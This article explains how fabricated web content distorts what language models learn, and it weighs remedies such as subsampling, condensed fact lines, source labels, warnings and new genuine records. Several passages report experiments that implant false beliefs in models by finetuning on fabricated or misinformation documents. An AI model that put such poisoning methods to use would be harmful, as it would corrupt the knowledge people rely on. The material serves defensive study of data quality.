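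Training on new documents is usually better than repeating old ones. When Li and colleagues replaced different mathematics texts with up to four passes over fewer texts, the model's performance barely fell, but with Wikipedia it fell clearly after two passes. In a test of quality filters, Sedova and colleagues found that training on a larger set of slightly lower-rated pages eventually worked better than repeating the top-rated 1%. A developer could therefore loosen the filter for a subject where most pages are genuine, but where most are fake, a looser filter could admit more fakes along with the genuine pages.

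### Fewer facts or shorter ones

Some genuine facts are too rare for a model to learn at all. Giving specialised text a larger share of the corpus can solve this, but it leaves less room for everything else. Gu and colleagues therefore tested two ways of making each fact appear more often without increasing that share.

The first is to discard a random part of the specialised collection. A model with 410 million parameters learned almost nothing from the full set of 1.28 million invented biographies, but it answered 23.5% of the questions correctly when the researchers kept a random quarter of them. Keeping half raised this to 37.5%, and keeping 56.25% raised it to 39.8%. At 62.5%, each biography again appeared too rarely for the model to learn it, and accuracy fell to near zero. The scores appear to count all the people in the original collection, including those discarded. If so, the model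 trained on a quarter of the biographies had learned about 94% of the facts it was shown.

The method also worked on Wikipedia biographies. When biographies made up 10% of the training text, discarding half of them quadrupled the number of facts a model learned.

The drawback is that the model never sees the discarded facts. This may be acceptable for a million equally important biographies, but a rare subject could vanish. If a developer keeps a random half of a natural history archive that has four documents on peachicks, there is a 1 in 16 chance of losing all four. Random deletion also removes fakes and genuine records at the same average rate, so it doesn't change the expected balance between them. A developer could instead delete only records of well-documented species, though Gu and colleagues did not test that.

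Their second method condenses each Wikipedia biography to a line with the person's name, birth date and occupation, then adds these lines to the collection while keeping the collection at 10% of the corpus. Because the lines are so short, a small amount of text repeats many facts. When the lines amounted to a tenth of the original text, each fact appeared roughly twice as often and the model learned four times as many facts. At three-tenths, each fact appeared roughly three times as often and the model learned 20 times as many. A small increase in frequency can have such a large effect if many facts were just below the threshold for learning.

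A short line leaves out most of the document. "Peachick: brown" omits the bird's age, the markings on its back and the photographer's name, and a reader could take it to mean that peachicks stay brown. Someone also has to choose which pages to condense, because a program that condenses all 1,000 pages about peachicks will produce 900 lines from fabricated pages, making false claims easier to learn as well as true ones.

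### Telling the model where a document came from

Weighting treats every passage of a chosen document alike. A source label instead gives the model the document's origin, and the model learns during training whether that origin matters. Most developers discard this information. *The SMeL Test* (2025), which tests whether models can judge sources, points out that models have to distinguish sources mainly by superficial features of style.

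The strongest result in favour of labels comes from Allen-Zhu and Li. Adding junk biographies to their training data had cut the amount of useful information a model stored by a factor of 20. When they put the same special marker before every useful biography, the reduction shrank to a factor of 2, although nothing indicated what the marker meant. But the junk didn't contradict the useful biographies, so the experiment didn't test whether a marker helps when two records conflict.

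Web addresses are a more practical label because developers usually have them already. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), Gao, Wettig and colleagues put the website's name before each page during the first 90% of training and left it out for the rest, so that the model would also work without labels. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way matched the average test score of an ordinary model, despite being trained on a third less text. The label could also steer the finished model, which scored 60.9% on a test of common sense when the prompt began with the address of a trivia website and 53.6% when it began with the address of the message board 4chan.

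Scrambled addresses also helped, which led Gao and colleagues to conclude that labels mainly group documents by source. An invented address for a quiz website also improved answers, so an address does not work by certifying that a page is true.

In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) could not reproduce the overall gain with the same method, though they used different data and tests. A model trained their way, with web addresses on 90% of the text throughout, did as well after 60 billion tokens as an ordinary model after 100 billion, but only when the prompt included five worked examples. Adding a quality score to each page did not help, and combining it with the address removed the benefit. The score measured how educational a page was, so the result doesn't rule out that a label for verified records could help.

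Labels can even make a model worse. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that they can weaken a model's ability to infer what kind of text it is processing when there is little context. A short question such as "What colour is a baby peacock?" provides very little context.

### Can a model learn which sources to trust?

Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested this directly in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They gave famous people random nicknames and trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on questions and answers about them. Separate sentences linked each nickname to a person, and each of these sentences began with one of two meaningless strings of letters. Sentences with the first string always agreed with the answers, and those with the second never did.

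The researchers then continued training on new nicknames, with links but no questions. The model later answered questions about these people better if the reliable string had introduced the link. Nothing in this training showed whether the new links were correct, so the model must have carried over something it had learned about the strings. A developer would want this for a rare subject, where training data can seldom confirm a claim but may confirm other claims from the same source.

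The effect was small, and it had several weaknesses:

- The model also partly absorbed links from the unreliable source, even though they made its answers slightly worse.
- When asked directly who a nickname referred to, it did better with links that began with a completely new string than with the reliable one. This oddity disappeared when the researchers combined the two stages of training.
- The effect became noticeable only at about a billion parameters and depended on the order of words in the sentence.
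- All the datasets were artificial, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues had no conclusive explanation for the effect.

When the strings indicated reliability correctly in 95% of cases, the model absorbed false links from the reliable source more than true ones from the unreliable source. Similarly, a model could absorb false claims from a paper in a good medical journal more than correct ones from an obscure website. It would also have little basis for trusting small sources. A breeder's five-page website, for example, contains few claims to compare with other documents, so a label for a whole category, such as "museum archive", might work better than one for each website.

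Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, found that models can rely on a label far too much. They trained three models with seven to nine billion parameters on multiple-choice questions in which a score of 5 always marked the right option. When they moved the score to a wrong option, the models chose that option 97% to 100% of the time. Without any scores, the models still answered 72% to 78% of the questions correctly, so an ordinary test would have missed the problem. An instruction to ignore the score made almost no difference in two of the three models. In a related test, one of the models chose a wrong option marked by the score 95% of the time if the score had always been right during training, but 5% of the time if it had been right only half the time.

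These scores appeared next to the options when the model answered, whereas a source label on a training document does not have to appear in a user's question. The risk is more direct in retrieval, where a website could copy a trusted archive's label. Developers would need to label documents themselves, based on where they obtained them, instead of accepting the labels a page displays.

Labels can be useful even if the model learns nothing about reliability. Mo and colleagues, whose models learned to name the dataset behind an answer, also trained the models to refuse questions related to a chosen dataset. When a developer put that dataset's tag before a prompt, the models refused almost every question related to it and almost none of the others. A developer who discovered that a collection of peafowl pictures was mostly fake could stop such a model from using what it had learned there, without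 retraining. The model would then refuse questions about peachicks, which is better than giving false answers but would not restore the genuine information.

### Why warnings on false documents fail

If a developer keeps a document known to be false and adds a warning, the warning may barely reduce a model's belief in the document's claims. *Negation Neglect* (2026) tested this by finetuning models (training already trained models further) on documents with fabricated claims. Belief in the claims rose from 2.5% before finetuning to 92.4% afterwards, and it still rose to 88.6% when the documents carried warnings that the claims were false.

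Corrections that gave specific information helped only partly, while putting the denial into the claim itself worked far better. For example, a page about peachicks would read "Baby peacocks are not blue" instead of "Warning: this article is false. Baby peacocks are blue."

A likely explanation is that training still rewards the model for predicting every word after the warning, including "blue". The easiest way to do this is to make "blue" more probable after "baby peacocks are", whether or not a warning came first. When the sentence itself contains the denial, the model has to predict different words.

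Slocum and colleagues found something similar when they began false documents with a notice saying that the text was written to make a model believe something false. The notice reduced belief in outrageous claims but made little or no difference to plausible ones. The models could easily recognise the documents as false when asked, so they could interpret the notice but did not apply it during training. An instruction to pretend that the information was true largely prevented the belief, perhaps because it gave the model a reason to produce the words other than believing them. It is unclear how a developer could add such an instruction to millions of web pages.

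Even a denial within the sentence may not affect everything a model infers from it. In a side experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues replaced their meaningless strings with "is" and "is not". The model learned the "is" statements better than the "is not" statements when asked directly who a nickname referred to, but not when asked about details such as the country where the person had lived.

Rewriting the document is more promising. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) tested this with Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20 that reported more than 180 arrests for arson in New South Wales. Police said 183 people had faced legal action, but only 24 were charged with allegedly lighting fires on purpose. Models trained on the false posts reported arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with three for models trained on corrected versions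 of the same posts and one for models trained on unrelated text. The numbers are small, and the result for the false posts ranged from two to eight out of twelve answers across the three training runs.

A falsehood that a model has learned may still affect its output after correction. In another experiment, Tian and Rizoiu taught models false capitals, then played a guessing game in which a fixed rule used the models' yes-or-no answers to pick the capital from eight cities. Training on true statements restored the models' direct answers, but not their results in the game. A developer who checks only whether a chatbot now describes peachicks as brown could miss errors in its advice on identifying a chick.

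All these experiments used finetuning, often with many documents about the same few claims. In pretraining, a debunking page is one among billions, and the data also contains many other warnings from which the model might learn what a warning means. Nobody appears to have tested whether warnings work better in pretraining. Until someone does, developers have good reason to delete documents they know to be false instead of keeping them with a label.

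Fact-checkers can reduce the risk by writing sentences that contain the correction, such as "peachicks are brown, and the blue ones are AI-made pictures". A page that repeats "baby peacocks are bright blue" five times under the heading "False" may still teach a model the wrong colour. Hoaxes and retracted papers pose the same problem, because a notice at the top of a fabricated case report leaves every false sentence below it unchanged. A journal could replace the public text with a short statement that the patient never existed, and keep the original available to researchers on request.

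### Adding genuine records

New genuine records raise *g* directly, and they can contain information that repeating existing records would not provide. Adding 100 genuine pages to an existing 100 lowers the weight needed to match 900 fakes from 9 to 4.5, which is close to the range where most of the experiments on repetition still found a benefit. Another 700 genuine pages would make weighting unnecessary.

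This is a modest amount of work for many subjects. A few peafowl breeders could photograph several hundred chicks in one season. The pictures should show chicks of different ages from different broods, because 100 photographs of one chick on one afternoon add very little variety. The captions should include "baby peacock" as well as "peachick".

Other subjects depend on institutions. Museums and archives hold specimens, letters and photographs that have never been online, and digitising them is often the only way to add genuine records of a past event. Someone has to check the scans, because faulty scanning produced the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy". Fieldwork grants could pay for photographs of species that still have too few images for iNaturalist's classifier. Institutions can also pay speakers of a small language to write and record new material, since contributions from speakers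 were something the Greenlandic Wikipedia hardly ever had.

Genuine records are harder to add for rare diseases. If doctors know of only twelve patients in the world, nobody can produce a hundred new case reports, and privacy rules limit what hospitals may publish about those twelve. Follow-up reports on the same patients would still add genuine information about how the disease develops.

AI developers can also license collections that experts already maintain, such as archives of reviewed wildlife photographs or databases of medical cases. These help with weighting because the owner knows where each record came from, so the developer doesn't have to pick genuine records out of the web one by one. But a private licence helps only the company that pays for it. A chatbot that searches the web will find the records only if the owner also publishes them.
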